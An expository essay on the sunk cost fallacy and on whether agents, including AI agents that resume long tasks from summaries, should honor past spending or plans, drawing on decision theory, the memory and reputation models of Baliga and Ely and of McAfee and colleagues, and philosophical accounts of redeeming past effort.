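# Should advanced AI agents honor sunk costs and past plans?

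## What it means to honor a sunk cost or a past plan

A sunk cost is money, time, effort or another resource that an agent has already spent and cannot recover. A nonrefundable hotel deposit is a sunk cost, and so are the years a student has put into a degree. According to economics textbooks and the standard theory of rational choice, an agent deciding what to do next should ignore sunk costs and compare only future costs and benefits. People often do otherwise. They sit through films they dislike because they paid for the seat, and they argue for continuing a hopeless war so that the dead will not have died in vain. Economists call this the sunk cost fallacy. Philosophers who doubt that it is always a mistake often prefer Robert Nozick's more neutral phrase, "honoring sunk costs". An agent honors a sunk cost when it continues because of what it has spent, and would have stopped if it had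 spent nothing and all else were equal.

Plans raise a related question. If an agent chose a course of action last month but would not choose it today, does the earlier choice give it any reason to continue? Both questions matter for AI agents because they work on long tasks, spend money and computing time along the way, and may find before they finish that their goal or instructions have changed.

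### The textbook rule

Government manuals for appraising public projects state the rule simply. Transport for NSW, the transport agency of New South Wales, tells analysts to leave all past or sunk costs out of a cost-benefit analysis and count only new spending. Transport Scotland's *Reporting of Costs in the Financial Case* (2016) explains that an appraisal exists to support decisions, so the relevant costs are those that someone can still decide about. Its definition of sunk costs includes irrevocable commitments, so a bill that no decision can now avoid is sunk even before anyone pays it.

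Suppose a firm has spent $60,000 on a project. Finishing it will take another $40,000, and the market has weakened, so the finished product will bring in only $65,000. Continuing is therefore worth $25,000. Whether the firm should continue depends on what else it could do with the same people and money. If the best alternative is worth $30,000 after its own costs, the firm should switch. If the alternative is worth $20,000, the firm should continue. The finished project would lose $35,000 overall in either case, so that loss doesn't determine the choice. Counting the $60,000 lowers the value of both options equally, so the difference between them stays at $5,000. With the $30,000 alternative, the firm loses $35,000 by finishing and $30,000 by switching. With the $20,000 alternative, it loses $35,000 by finishing and $40,000 by switching.

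The textbook rule of ignoring sunk costs can favor finishing a project as well as quitting it. If a firm has spent 60 on a project that needs another 40 and will return 65, finishing it nets 25 from that point on. A manager who finishes because the firm has already spent 60 loses 5 if the alternative is worth 30. If the alternative is worth only 20, a manager loses the same amount by quitting on the ground that nobody should spend 100 to get 65. Psychologists have found people making this second mistake too, and Doody (2020) discusses it as the "reverse sunk cost effect" in *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*. In his example, a buyer plans to renovate an old house and resell it, but the property market falls and he sells the house as it stands, although he would have finished the renovation if the house had been a gift.

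Not all money recorded as spent is sunk. If the firm could sell its leftover materials for 10, but only by stopping now, 10 of the 60 is still recoverable. Switching to an alternative worth 20 would then yield 30, and the firm should switch after all.

### Decision trees and backward induction

To see what the firm could have foreseen, we need to start the example before it spent anything. Decision theorists draw such a problem as a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur, and call each point of choice a node. Suppose the firm thought a strong market (the product brings in 200) and a weak one (65) were equally likely. Suppose also that the alternative worth 30 stays open throughout.

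```
Node 1
├─ decline, and take the alternative: 30
└─ start, paying 60
   ├─ strong market (1/2) ─ Node 2: finish 160, or switch 30
   └─ weak market (1/2) ─── Node 3: finish 25, or switch 30
```

The figures at nodes 2 and 3 leave out the 60, which the firm has spent by the time it gets there.

Backward induction solves the tree from the last choices to the first. At node 3 the firm would switch, since 30 is more than 25. At node 2 it would finish. Given those predictions, starting at node 1 has an expected value of ½ × 160 + ½ × 30 − 60 = 35, which is more than the 30 from declining, so the firm should start. The result is a plan, which specifies what to do at every node an agent might reach, including when to stop. Here the plan is to start, then finish if the market is strong and switch if it is weak.

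The same calculation can be used to measure the effect of honoring sunk costs. If the firm knows in advance that it will finish at node 3 regardless, because it will already have spent 60, it must replace the 30 in the calculation with 25. This lowers the expected value of starting by 2.5, to 32.5.

Prediction matters most to an agent who expects to disagree with its own later choices. The usual illustration is Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to stay on their island. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, he can have the crew tie him to the mast and get home with some humiliation, or he can sail unbound and later choose between staying with the Sirens and sailing on. He would most like to sail unbound and then go home, but he knows that the song will change what he wants and that he will stay. Naive choice means picking the plan that looks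 best now without asking whether one will later follow it, so a naive Odysseus sails unbound and never reaches home. Sophisticated choice means predicting one's later choices and picking the best plan one will in fact carry out, which for Odysseus is being tied to the mast.

### Separability and the opera ticket

The calculation at node 3 used only 25 and 30. This relies on an assumption that Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls decision-tree separability. He defines it as the claim that whether an option at a node is rational does not depend on any part of the tree that the agent cannot reach from that node. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, builds the same idea into his definitions. He treats each node as the start of a new, smaller tree and fixes the choice there without reference to any earlier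 intention. Separability makes both past expenses and past plans irrelevant to whether a choice is rational, which is why the philosopher Edward McClennen, who thinks that plans should sometimes bind, rejects it.

Doody shows how honoring a sunk cost conflicts with separability. You paid $100 for a ticket to *La Traviata* that you can neither return nor pass on. On the night, you would rather stay in. If you had found the ticket in the street, you would stay home, but because you paid for it, you go. More generally, Doody says you honor sunk costs if you choose one option over another but, holding all else fixed, would have chosen the other had you not sunk the costs. Someone who bought the ticket and someone who found it have the same options that evening, with the same outcomes if all else is held fixed, so under separability they should make the same choice. If the buyer goes and the finder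 stays, the difference must come from a part of the decision tree that neither can still reach.

The condition "holding all else fixed" matters because past spending can change your present situation. Suppose you bought a ticket for $100 and still want to go, but without it you would have had to pay $1,000 at the door and would have stayed home. Going is not a judgment about your past spending, because going is now free for you. Doody points out that you should be compared with someone who faces the same remaining decision tree but has no history behind it. Someone who found the ticket would still have $100 more than you. Bass, in *Sunk Costs*, removes that difference by imagining two couples halfway to a resort who would all have a better weekend at home. One couple paid a nonrefundable $100 deposit, while the other paid nothing but started with $100 less. Their assets, preferences and prospects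 now match, so under the standard theory, both should turn back. Correcting for the difference in assets is trivial for an opera-goer but not for a company that has spent most of its cash, because being short of cash is a present fact that the textbook rule gives no reason to overlook.

Feelings pose a harder problem. If not using the ticket would spoil the buyer's evening with guilt, that guilt is a future consequence, and going to the opera to avoid it need not violate separability. Doody admits that it is unclear whether the test should hold such guilt fixed. Bass extends the worry to promises. In his example, he promises to take in a neighbor's mail and then falls ill, so that the trouble of doing it exactly balances the neighbor's likely annoyance. Most people would think the promise still counts, though it lies in the past just as a deposit does. A defender of the standard theory can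 reply that being a promise-keeper is a current asset, which Bass would lose by breaking the promise. But then someone else can count "being a person who honors sunk costs" as an asset and use it to justify driving to the resort. Bass does not recommend the drive, but he concludes that the standard theory is incomplete.

Gustafsson restricts this kind of redescription. If an agent may describe outcomes as finely as it likes, no sequence of choices could count as irrational, so he would treat two outcomes as different only where rationality permits someone to prefer one to the other. That seems right, but it leaves open whether it is reasonable to care about the difference between staying home and staying home with a wasted ticket. The arguments from redeemed effort, integrity and regret are meant to show that it sometimes is.

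### An expense is not a plan

Honoring an expense and honoring a plan can require different actions, though they are easy to confuse because both look like persistence. In the firm's tree, the firm initially planned to switch if the market turned out weak. At node 3, honoring that plan means switching, while honoring the 60 already spent means finishing. The two can also conflict under a budget cap. If the firm had resolved to stop as soon as the total bill would pass 80, then with 60 spent and 40 to come, that plan would require stopping, even if the alternative were worth only 20 and a fresh comparison favored finishing.

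| Alternative is worth | Plan adopted at the outset | Fresh comparison | Honoring the 60 | Honoring the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Switch if the market is weak | Switch | Finish | Switch |
| 30 | Finish whatever happens | Switch | Finish | Finish |
| 20 | Stop if the total would pass 80 | Finish | Finish, as it would anyway | Stop |

If a firm planned to finish a project whatever happened, an observer who sees it continue cannot tell whether it is honoring the sunk cost or the plan. Telling them apart would require varying the spending and the plan separately.

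Doody does this for the opera with two kinds of ticket buyer. One wants to become a person who likes opera, and she buys the ticket to make her future self go whether she feels like it or not. The other buys the ticket only to have the option, and plans to stay home if he isn't in the mood. On the night, neither feels like going. The first buyer carries out her plan by going. Doody thinks the second buyer may also feel that he ought to use the ticket. If he does, the feeling cannot be loyalty to a plan, because his plan was to stay home. Doody traces it to the wish to hide one's bad luck and changes of heart. The evidence is partly introspective, and Doody grants that some readers will feel nothing in the second buyer's place. He needs only some cases with that structure, and he offers the Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding. It is hard to believe that the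 two governments had wanted the aircraft whether or not it made financial sense.

People can also lose money without feeling any pressure to honor the loss. In another of his cases, a clerk at the opera's ticket booth changes a customer's $1,000 bill and hands over nine $100 bills and, by mistake, a ticket that looks like a tenth. Like an ordinary buyer, the customer is out $100 and holds a ticket, but feels no pressure to attend.

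### What can change midway

An agent may reopen a decision because it has learned something, because it now wants something different, or because someone else has given it a new instruction. How much a past plan should count depends heavily on which of these has happened.

New information is the easiest to handle when the plan already allows for it. The firm's tree had a branch for a weak market, so a firm that switches at node 3 is still following its plan. Unforeseen news is harder because the plan has no branch for it. Hammond proposes that after each decision the agent cut the tree down to what remains, add the possibilities it has since noticed, and choose again. He illustrates the danger of skipping the middle step with a chess blunder. In 2006 the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, playing the program Deep Fritz, moved his queen on move 34 and allowed checkmate on the next move. He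 had been calculating the line since move 29. On Hammond's reading, Kramnik had become so fixed on his earlier plan that he failed to revise his picture of the board. This is a conjecture, as Kramnik himself could not explain the move. In any case, he did not see the mate, so he was not treating the plan as a reason to ignore it.

Preferences can change without any new information. The Sirens' song changes what Odysseus wants but tells him nothing new about the island. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who consistently plans to save for retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers one more small indulgence. By contrast, when the market weakens, the manager who drew up the firm's plan would agree that it should switch if she had the new information. The worker's earlier and later selves would disagree even if they knew all the same facts,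 so they would not both accept a departure from the plan as a correction, and one has to ask which of them should prevail.

A new instruction comes from outside the agent, as it does for Odysseus's crew. In Hammond's retelling, Odysseus gives them strict orders to ignore any later pleas for release and to tighten the ropes if they see him pleading. His own preferences change, but what the crew face is two conflicting orders from the same captain. They know which to obey only because he foresaw the conflict and settled it beforehand. Otherwise they would have had to judge whether he had changed his mind or was no longer in his right mind.

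The effect of an instruction also depends on why the agent was doing the task. Suppose the owner of the firm telephones at node 2, with the market strong, and orders the manager to drop the project. The market hasn't changed, so by the old figures finishing is still worth 160. But if the manager took on the project only because the owner wanted it, she no longer has a reason to finish, and the 160 no longer measures anything she wants. If the project had become her final goal, something she pursues for its own sake, finishing would still be worth 160 to her and the order would be one more obstacle to it.

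## Past spending as evidence, progress and signal

Under separability, an agent doesn't treat a past expense as a reason in itself, but it may still respond to whatever the expense has changed. A half-dug canal takes less work to finish than a new one, canceling a project can damage a manager's reputation, and an old invoice may be the only remaining evidence of a calculation that everyone has forgotten. An agent that continues for such reasons can appear to honor sunk costs without breaking any textbook rule. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that this happens in a broad range of situations, because past spending often carries information, affects reputations, or leaves people short of money or time.

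### Progress, switching costs and the option to finish

Work already done lowers the cost of finishing, and any comparison of future costs and benefits should include the remaining cost. Walton, in *The Sunk Costs Fallacy or Argument from Waste*, describes Hillary, who has paid for a canal that is now half complete. Completing it would cost just as little if the existing half were a natural feature of the landscape. Progress therefore gives someone who paid for the canal the same reason to finish it as someone who found it.

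Biologists once disagreed about this. In 1972 Robert Trivers proposed that mothers are less likely than fathers to abandon their young because they have invested more in them. Richard Dawkins and T. R. Carlisle replied in 1976 that a parent does better to favor an older offspring because it needs less further investment. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* describes an experiment on mice that separated past investment from future prospects. Maestripieri and Alleva let mothers raise litters of four or eight pups, and removed four pups from some of the larger litters a few hours before putting a male intruder in the cage. Mothers who then had eight pups defended them harder than mothers who had four. Mothers whose litters had been cut from eight to four fought no harder than those who had raised four all along.

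How much an expense brings a project closer to completion depends on the task. In a passage that the essay quotes, McAfee and colleagues discuss this in terms of the hazard, the chance that the next unit of spending will complete the project, given that nothing so far has. If a key is in one of ten drawers, the chance of finding it is 1 in 10 for the first drawer and 1 in 4 for the next one after six have turned out empty. The hazard has risen, so the six failures are a reason to go on. For someone trying to roll a six, the hazard stays at 1 in 6 however many rolls have failed. McAfee and colleagues conclude that the size of the past investment can make no difference to a rational decision about continuing only when the hazard is exactly constant.

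Switching has its own costs. At node 3 of the firm's tree, finishing was worth 25 and the alternative 30. If moving the staff and canceling contracts would cost an uncounted 6, switching would be worth only 24, and the firm should finish.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* also describes a hypothetical program that is not very intelligent and is too optimistic about new projects. It always switches to the option it rates highest, so it never commits the sunk cost fallacy, but it also never finishes anything. If it rates every new project at 26 when each is really worth 20, it will keep abandoning projects worth 25. A program that corrected its estimates would not need to consider what it had spent, but an agent that can't correct them may do better with a crude rule of finishing what it starts. The economist Felix Hoeffler, whose 2008 paper the essay discusses, suggests that people consider sunk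 costs for a related reason. They give up some gains by persisting, but they learn faster what their choices are worth, because people who keep quitting early seldom find out.

Abandonment can also be hard to undo. Suppose the 25 at node 3 is an average, and finishing is equally likely to be worth 15 or 35. The firm can find out which by paying 2 to keep the team together for another month. It would then finish in the good case and take the alternative in the bad one, for an expected value of ½ × 35 + ½ × 30 − 2 = 30.5, slightly better than the 30 from switching now. If the two possible values are −25 and 75, the average is still 25, but waiting is worth ½ × 75 + ½ × 30 − 2 = 50.5. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open its option value, and it tends to rise with the spread of possible outcomes. McAfee and colleagues point out that a large loss is evidence of a wide spread.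 A firm that has just lost heavily may therefore have more reason to keep its project going, even if its average forecast is no better than before.

They also argue that an agent with little time left may rationally stay with a project it would have dropped earlier, because it has fewer months in which to recover what it would put into something new.

### Spending as a record of forgotten reasons

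The reasons above hold for an agent that remembers everything. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely (2011) consider an agent with limited memory. One of their examples is a PhD student who has no written record of why he went to graduate school but knows he has been there for five years. They argue that the sunk cost is evidence about the forgotten reasons, and that a rational agent in this position should use it.

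A simple case shows the inference. Suppose an agent considers 100 projects, of which 50 are good and 50 bad. Its judgment is decent but imperfect, so it invests in a good project with probability 0.9 and in a bad one with probability 0.2. It will then invest in 45 good projects and 10 bad ones. If it later remembers only that it invested in a certain project, it should put the chance that the project is good at

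(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 45/55 ≈ 0.82.

Before the agent remembered the investment, the right figure was 0.5. The agent isn't trying to recover its money, because a note recording the earlier verdict would have supported the same conclusion.

In this example only the fact of investing matters. In Baliga and Ely's model, the amount can matter too. An investor first learns a project's expected value, X, and the cost of starting it. If she starts, she later learns the cost of completing it and decides whether to pay. If she still remembers X, she should complete the project whenever the completion cost is no more than X, whatever she paid to start. If she has forgotten X but remembers the starting cost, the best she can do is compare the completion cost with the average X of the projects she would have started at that cost. That average rises with the starting cost, because she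 would need a higher X to justify paying more to start. So the more she paid to start, the more she should be willing to pay to finish. Baliga and Ely call this the Concorde effect.

They tested the idea on 100 MBA students. Each project was worth 7 or 12, cost 1 or 6 to start, and cost 1 or 10 to complete. The students made all their decisions about starting 20 projects before they returned to any of them. On returning to a project, they saw what they had paid and two numbers, one of which was the project's value. Sometimes both numbers were 12, so the value was certain. When the numbers were 7 and 12, a student had to remember or infer which was right. A project worth 7 that costs 6 to start can at best break even, so a student who had paid 6 could infer that the value was 12 and should have paid the 10 to complete it. A student who had paid 1 would have started the project either way,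 and so could not infer its value from the payment. The expected value was 9.5, so that student should not have paid 10 to complete the project.

Students completed the following shares of the projects that would cost another 10:

| Value on returning | Paid 1 to start | Paid 6 to start |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 12 | 90% | 58% |
| Either 7 or 12 | 34% | 43% |

The top row is surprising because everyone there should have paid 10 to get 12, but many of those who had already paid 6 refused, as if they were comparing 12 with a total bill of 16. Hiding the value reversed the order. The 9-point gap in the bottom row could easily be chance, but the swing of about 41 points between the rows is unlikely to be. Among the students who never quit when they knew the value was 12, the completion rates with a hidden value were 32% and 50%.

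This only partly supports the theory. Baliga and Ely's model predicts no effect of past spending in the top row, and in the bottom row more than half of those who had paid 6 abandoned a project they had good reason to complete. Baliga and Ely suggest that people bring a default rule from everyday life, where high early costs are often a sign of high later costs, and switch to a different rule when they notice that they have forgotten something.

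### Overruns as evidence of difficulty

That default rule is often sound. But in Baliga and Ely's model, when higher starting costs predict lower long-run profits, a high sunk cost is also a reason to expect less from the project. This second effect can be larger or smaller than the first. In their numerical example, raising the starting cost makes completion less likely when that cost is small and more likely when it is large. They also cite a survey by Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990), in which petroleum geologists were less willing to go on exploring the more dry wells a company had drilled, though dry wells are evidence about the oil field as well as a sunk cost.

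Repeated failure can be informative in the same way. Suppose a programmer thinks a bug is equally likely to be easy, with a 1-in-2 chance of success at each attempt, or hard, with a 1-in-20 chance. Her first attempt has a 27.5% chance of working. After three failures, she should put the probability that the bug is easy at about 13%, and her next attempt has about an 11% chance of working. Her prospects get worse because each failure makes it more likely that the bug is hard, whereas the search through the drawers grew more promising with each failure because the searcher knew the key was there.

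Both inferences matter to an AI agent whose task is too long to keep the whole record in view, and which may therefore resume from a summary of its earlier work. Suppose the summary shows that the agent has spent two million tokens (word fragments used to measure text) rewriting a payment system, but not why it chose to rewrite the system instead of repairing it. With the probabilities used above, the resumed agent should put the chance that rewriting was a good idea at 0.82. Now suppose it also sees that the work has used twice its budget, which happens to one in ten good rewrites but six in ten bad ones. Of the original 100 projects, 4.5 good ones and 6 bad ones would fit both facts, so the probability drops to 0.43. The spending is evidence for the rewrite because the agent chose it, but it also counts against the rewrite because it was more than the agent had expected to need.

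An agent can easily misuse past spending as evidence in a plan's favor. If the user ordered the rewrite, the agent would have spent the tokens whatever it thought of the idea, so the spending is no evidence of the agent's own earlier judgment. If the summary gives the reasons for the rewrite, the agent should assess those reasons and not add the spending as further support, since that would count the same judgment twice.

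Double counting gets worse over several interruptions. Suppose a second run continues only because it sees that the first run invested, and a third run then finds two rounds of spending in the summary. If the third run treats them as two independent judgments, it will raise the probability from 0.82 to 0.95, although no run has assessed the merits since the first. Baliga and Ely mention a model by Hirshleifer and Welch (2002) in which an individual who remembers past actions, but not the information behind them, tends to repeat them. An agent can avoid most of the problem by writing its estimate and its reasons into the summary. Likewise, an experimenter who finds a language model persisting after heavy spending would need to know how much of its earlier reasoning the model could still see.

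### Reputation

Even an agent that remembers its reasons may have to deal with people who never knew them. Suppose a manager's employer cannot observe her judgment directly but can see whether she finishes what she starts. If she cancels a project, the employer may conclude that she should never have begun it. In one model by McAfee and colleagues, an agent loses reputation by reversing course on an initial investment and so has a reason to continue. The damage to the manager's reputation lies in the future, so she can count it under the textbook rule.

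A manager may have a good reason to finish a project that her firm would be better off canceling. At node 3 the firm loses 5 if she finishes the weak project when the alternative is worth 30. If canceling would lose her a promotion that she values at 8, she will finish it anyway. Politicians are in a similar position. Walton quotes Senator Denton, who defended a public works program by saying that ending it after $1.1 billion of investment would be "an unconscionable waste". Walton calls this an extreme case of the fallacy but also notes that a politician who cancels an unpromising project risks losing office. An owner who wants such projects stopped should look at what the manager stands to lose by stopping them, since a lecture on sunk costs won't change that. Even then, the manager may evade the owner's efforts. According to *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, this happened when one bank tried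 to stop its loan officers from clinging to bad loans, though the results seem to have improved overall.

Reputation can also make an agent's promises believable. The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics center, gives the example of a friend who doubts that you will come to a concert. Showing him your ticket may convince him if he knows that you hate to waste one. A firm can send a similar signal even if it never honors sunk costs. Walton reports a case from Jon Elster in which an electronics firm buys equipment to show its rivals that it means to stay in a market. Owning the equipment makes staying cheaper, so a rival who understands this should believe the signal.

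These benefits all depend on someone finding out. If the manager could cancel the project in complete secrecy, her reputation would give her no reason to finish it. Doody tries to avoid this limit. He argues that because people depend on being able to work together, we should expect them over time to care for its own sake about telling a flattering story of their past, which maintains their standing as desirable teammates. In a footnote, he raises an objection to his own argument, that you don't show poking yourself in the eye is rational by describing a case where someone pays you a very large sum to do it. The objection does apply to ordinary reputational arguments, which show that continuing can be beneficial but leave open whether the past expense is a reason to continue. Doody's argument avoids the objection only if wanting a flattering story is reasonable in itself, even when no teammate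 is watching.

### Using the tendency against temptation

Robert Nozick thought that a tendency to honor sunk costs could be useful to a person even when no one else is watching. In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991), he imagines that he would like to attend many concerts this year but knows he will often not feel like going when the evening comes. He could buy tickets at the door, but he buys them in advance because he knows he will hate to waste them and will therefore go more often. He wants to go when he buys the tickets, and afterward he is glad he went. He wants to stay home only for a short time in between, and the money he has already spent helps him resist that urge.

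Nozick asks whether we should accept a pill that would stop us from ever honoring sunk costs. He thinks taking it might be unwise, since honoring sunk costs can help us resist temptation. But he grants that the tendency also does harm, so the answer depends on how often it helps or harms us and how much is at stake in each case.

David Ramsay Steele replied in 1996 that the example does not involve counting sunk costs. As Walton reports the argument, someone who has bought a ticket no longer has to pay for one on the night, so the earlier purchase has changed the later decision. Walton adds that a ticket-holder doesn't have to stand in line or worry that the concert will sell out, and he thinks part of Steele's case rests on such conveniences.

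Nozick stipulates that tickets will still be available, which removes the worry about a sold-out hall but leaves the price. On some evenings he would go if going were free but not if he had to pay at the door, like the opera-goer who would not have paid $1,000. Steele is right that on those evenings a ticket bought in advance gets Nozick to go, as he hoped, even though he ignores the sunk cost.

But on other evenings Nozick would rather stay home even if going were free. Only his dislike of waste can then get him to go, because the lower price isn't enough. Nozick has such evenings in mind, since he describes someone who prefers staying home to attending "for no monetary payment". In a similar case from Walton's collection, a family with $40 tickets drives 60 miles through a snowstorm to a basketball game and remarks on the way that they would have stayed home if the tickets had been a gift.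 Using the tickets would have been free either way, so Steele's explanation does not cover them.

Steele's reply shows that many advance purchases are poor evidence for Nozick's view, but it does not show that the tendency to honor sunk costs is useless. Nozick's argument is also limited. It can be rational to buy a ticket in advance if you know that having paid will make you go, but that doesn't make it rational to go because you paid. Nozick says only that, if the tendency is irrational, a person can rationally use it to counteract another irrationality.

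Someone without the tendency could resist temptation in other ways. Nozick lists several from the psychologist George Ainslie, including a bet with another person that one will not give in. If Nozick bets a friend $40 that he will go to the concert, he will lose $40 he still has if he stays home. That future loss gives even an agent that ignores sunk costs a reason to go. The pill would therefore do little harm to anyone who can easily arrange such bets, but more to someone who has only the tickets.

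### Whether the past counts in its own right

The remaining question is whether a past cost can be a reason for action "apart from the consideration of expected consequences", as Bass puts it. Testing this requires a case without the reasons discussed so far. Suppose Hillary's neighbor finds a natural channel identical to Hillary's half-finished canal. Finishing would cost each of them the same and bring the same gain. They have the same information about what lies ahead and the same alternatives. No one will judge either of them for what they do, and neither is struggling against a temptation. The only difference is that Hillary paid for the first half. According to the standard theory, Hillary has no more reason to dig than the neighbor. The philosopher Thomas Kelly disagrees for at least some such cases, because he thinks finishing a project can redeem the effort that went into it.

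## Redeeming past effort and keeping one's integrity

### Whether a sacrifice was in vain

Hillary and her neighbor own identical half-finished canals, but only Hillary paid for hers. In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), Kelly argues that a difference like this can matter. Hillary can't recover what she put in, but she can still affect whether it was for nothing. If she finishes the canal and people use it, her earlier work will have helped produce something valuable instead of just a ditch. Kelly says that someone who acts to keep past efforts from having been in vain "redeems those efforts", in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004). He thinks a person can reasonably want to do this.

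Kelly thinks past effort is redeemed only if it contributes to a valuable result, so he doesn't tell people to finish everything they start. His argument also doesn't depend on any guilt Hillary might feel about stopping. Suppose she would value redeeming her earlier work at 10, but the canal has only a 1-in-5 chance of ever carrying water. The prospect of redemption is then worth 2 to her. There is also a 4-in-5 chance that the canal fails and her new work is wasted too. If she assigns that waste a disvalue of 4, on top of the burden of the work itself, the expected disvalue is 3.2. Since this is greater than 2, her dislike of wasted effort is, on balance, a reason to stop.

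The philosopher Brian Weatherson, in a 2004 post on Kelly's paper, asked for a fuller theory of which past actions are worth redeeming. His example is Tony Clark, a baseball player whom the Boston Red Sox kept using long after it was clear he wouldn't justify his $5 million salary. Each time Clark played, the team got some use out of what it had paid for, but that was no reason to play him. Kelly often calls the things worth redeeming "sacrifices", and Weatherson wonders what distinguishes a sacrifice from a bad signing.

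Elizabeth Anderson (1993) gives a related example of restaurant owners who refuse to sell their business because of what selling would make of their life's work. They could have this reason even if they had never lost any money. It is closer to integrity than to a dislike of waste, since they want what they do now to fit with what they have spent their lives doing.

### Redeemed or merely offset

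Kelly's idea closely resembles a view in the philosophy of well-being. Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, denies that we can measure how good a life was by adding up how well off the person was at each moment. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, adapts one of his examples. Hal and Ian each have ten miserable years in a first marriage and ten happy years in a second. Hal's second marriage succeeds largely because of what he learned from the first, while Ian learned nothing useful. Portmore thinks Hal had the better life, even though their good and bad years match. *The Nature of Diachronic Welfare* quotes Velleman as saying that a misfortune that teaches us something is "not just offset but redeemed".

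An economist will object that the past is fixed. Portmore replies, first, that whether a sacrifice was pointless may depend on later events. Similarly, yesterday's forecast of rain was true if it rains today, even though today's rain had no effect on yesterday. Second, even if nothing can change how bad Hal's first marriage was, later events may change how much it counts against his life as a whole.

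Fred Feldman, whom Portmore discusses, doesn't share the intuition about Hal. He thinks the shape of a life matters only if the person notices it and is pleased by it. If he is right, redemption matters only as a future feeling, which the textbook rule already counts. Anyone who disagrees with him has to think that Hal's life went better than Ian's even if neither man ever thought about the connection.

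### Kauppinen's argument

Kauppinen (2020) argues in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* that it can be in a person's own interest to give weight to the past, even when the past neither affects the future nor provides evidence about it.

Kauppinen starts by agreeing with the economists about one case. If you have paid $120 for a concert, and someone then gives you a ticket for a band you would much rather hear on the same night, you should go and hear the better band. But he explains this differently. He says that a past investment is sunk if and only if nothing you can do, now or later, will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. Using the first ticket wouldn't make buying it a noticeably better investment, so the $120 is sunk. This definition is narrower than the usual one, which counts years of work as sunk because no option gives them back. For Kauppinen,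 they are not sunk if you can still change what they were worth.

To show that later acts can give past events a new significance, he borrows an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto. In 1618, even a chronicler who knew everything that had happened so far could not have known that the Thirty Years War had begun. Later events made the events of 1618 the start of that war without causing any change in them.

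But a change in significance isn't always a change in value. A flood in 2050 would make it true that someone born in 2000 was born fifty years before a flood, but it wouldn't make their life better or worse. Kauppinen therefore needs to link significance to well-being. He does so by arguing that people are agents who pursue aims over long periods, so their lives go better, in one respect, when their actions contribute to worthwhile aims. He compares two students who study hard for an entrance exam and die before learning that one passed and the other failed. Their experiences may have been identical, but Kauppinen thinks the life of the student who passed went somewhat better because his work had served its purpose.

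Kauppinen adds that success and failure matter more to people who have put more of their own effort and skill into an aim. A fossil hunter who plans an expedition, raises the money and digs for two weeks gains more from finding a complete dinosaur skeleton than a tourist does when a stray dog brings him the same bones one at a time. This gives Kauppinen an answer to Weatherson. Buying a concert ticket takes almost no effort, so it matters very little whether the buyer uses it. Hillary is in much the same position if she only wrote a check for her canal, but she has more to redeem if she spent ten years digging it.

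Kauppinen applies this to two career choices. Jerry, a lawyer who has recovered from alcoholism and drug addiction, has offers from two charities, one that helps immigrants and one that helps city teenagers, many of whom have drug problems. He would do equally well, be equally happy and do equal good in either job. Kauppinen thinks Jerry still has a reason to choose the teenagers' charity, because he would then use what he learned in his worst years and could regret them less.

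Kathy, a biologist, has spent nine years on a successful campaign against feeding a company's genetically modified corn to cattle. A university and the company each offer her a first-rate laboratory. If she joins the company, she must give up her campaign, and the company will soon undo what it achieved. Anyone whose choice had these effects would have a moral reason to refuse. Kauppinen thinks Kathy also has a self-interested reason, because she would be wrecking her own achievement. To isolate this reason, we can imagine a colleague who never campaigned but whose move to the company would do the same damage. Someone who thinks Kathy has no more reason to refuse than the colleague, apart from how she would feel, should reject Kauppinen's account.

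To rule out the influence of feelings, Kauppinen imagines that Jerry's offers come with a pill that makes him forget the relevant part of his past. The pill fits awkwardly with the rest of Kauppinen's argument, because Jerry's addiction is supposed to gain value by helping him understand the teenagers, and he has much less to draw on if he has forgotten it. The case works better if Jerry keeps his memories but never dwells on them.

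Redeeming an effort doesn't always mean finishing what one started. Jerry isn't completing an earlier project when he counsels teenagers, because he didn't drink in order to help anyone. Gilbert Harman observed in 1976 that people often adopt new ends that give significance to what they have already done, and Kauppinen approves of this. Dale Dorsey, who thinks we have duties to our past selves, would count only success in the original project as redeeming the effort. If Harman and Kauppinen are right, a person with ten years of work behind her may do best to take her skills elsewhere.

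Not every past aim deserves loyalty. In another of Kauppinen's examples, a man raised in a cult spent his teens filling a lake with trash, then left and took up designing solar cells. He should keep designing solar cells. If he had instead abandoned solar cells to join the cult, Kauppinen thinks it would be better for him to go back and finish them, other things being equal. The choice depends on which aim is worthwhile, and the more recent one gets only a default priority. Integrity has a similar limit. Kauppinen sees a kind of servility in someone who would spoil her own achievement for a lesser advantage, but not if she has changed her mind for good reason. If Kathy discovered that the corn was harmless, her nine years of campaigning would give her no reason to keep opposing it.

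### How much redemption is worth

Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, argues that a later success doesn't redeem a past sacrifice merely because the sacrifice led to it. In one example, Ayumi leaves her family and friends to become a songwriter in Los Angeles. She never makes a living from music, but through her part-time job in a coffee shop she meets a man who shares her love of the outdoors, and they are happy together. She wouldn't have met him if she had stayed home. Still, it would be odd to say that the relationship redeems what she gave up for music, because music plays no part in it.

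Liu's solution requires something to connect the bad event to the good one, such as a lesson learned from a mistake or a skill gained through a sacrifice. It must come from what was bad about the earlier event or from its cause, and it must be necessary for the later success or part of what makes that success good. If Ayumi became a music teacher, her training would meet these requirements, and her sacrifice would not have been entirely in vain.

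According to Liu, redemption leaves the bad years as bad as they were but reduces their weight in the person's life as a whole. She illustrates this with a former alcoholic named Ben, who is choosing between a prestigious law firm and a charity like Jerry's. His drinking years are worth −50, the law firm 50 and the charity 30. If working for the charity would redeem those years completely, their weight drops from 1 to 0:

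```
Law firm:  −50 × 1 + 50 = 0
Charity:   −50 × 0 + 30 = 30
```

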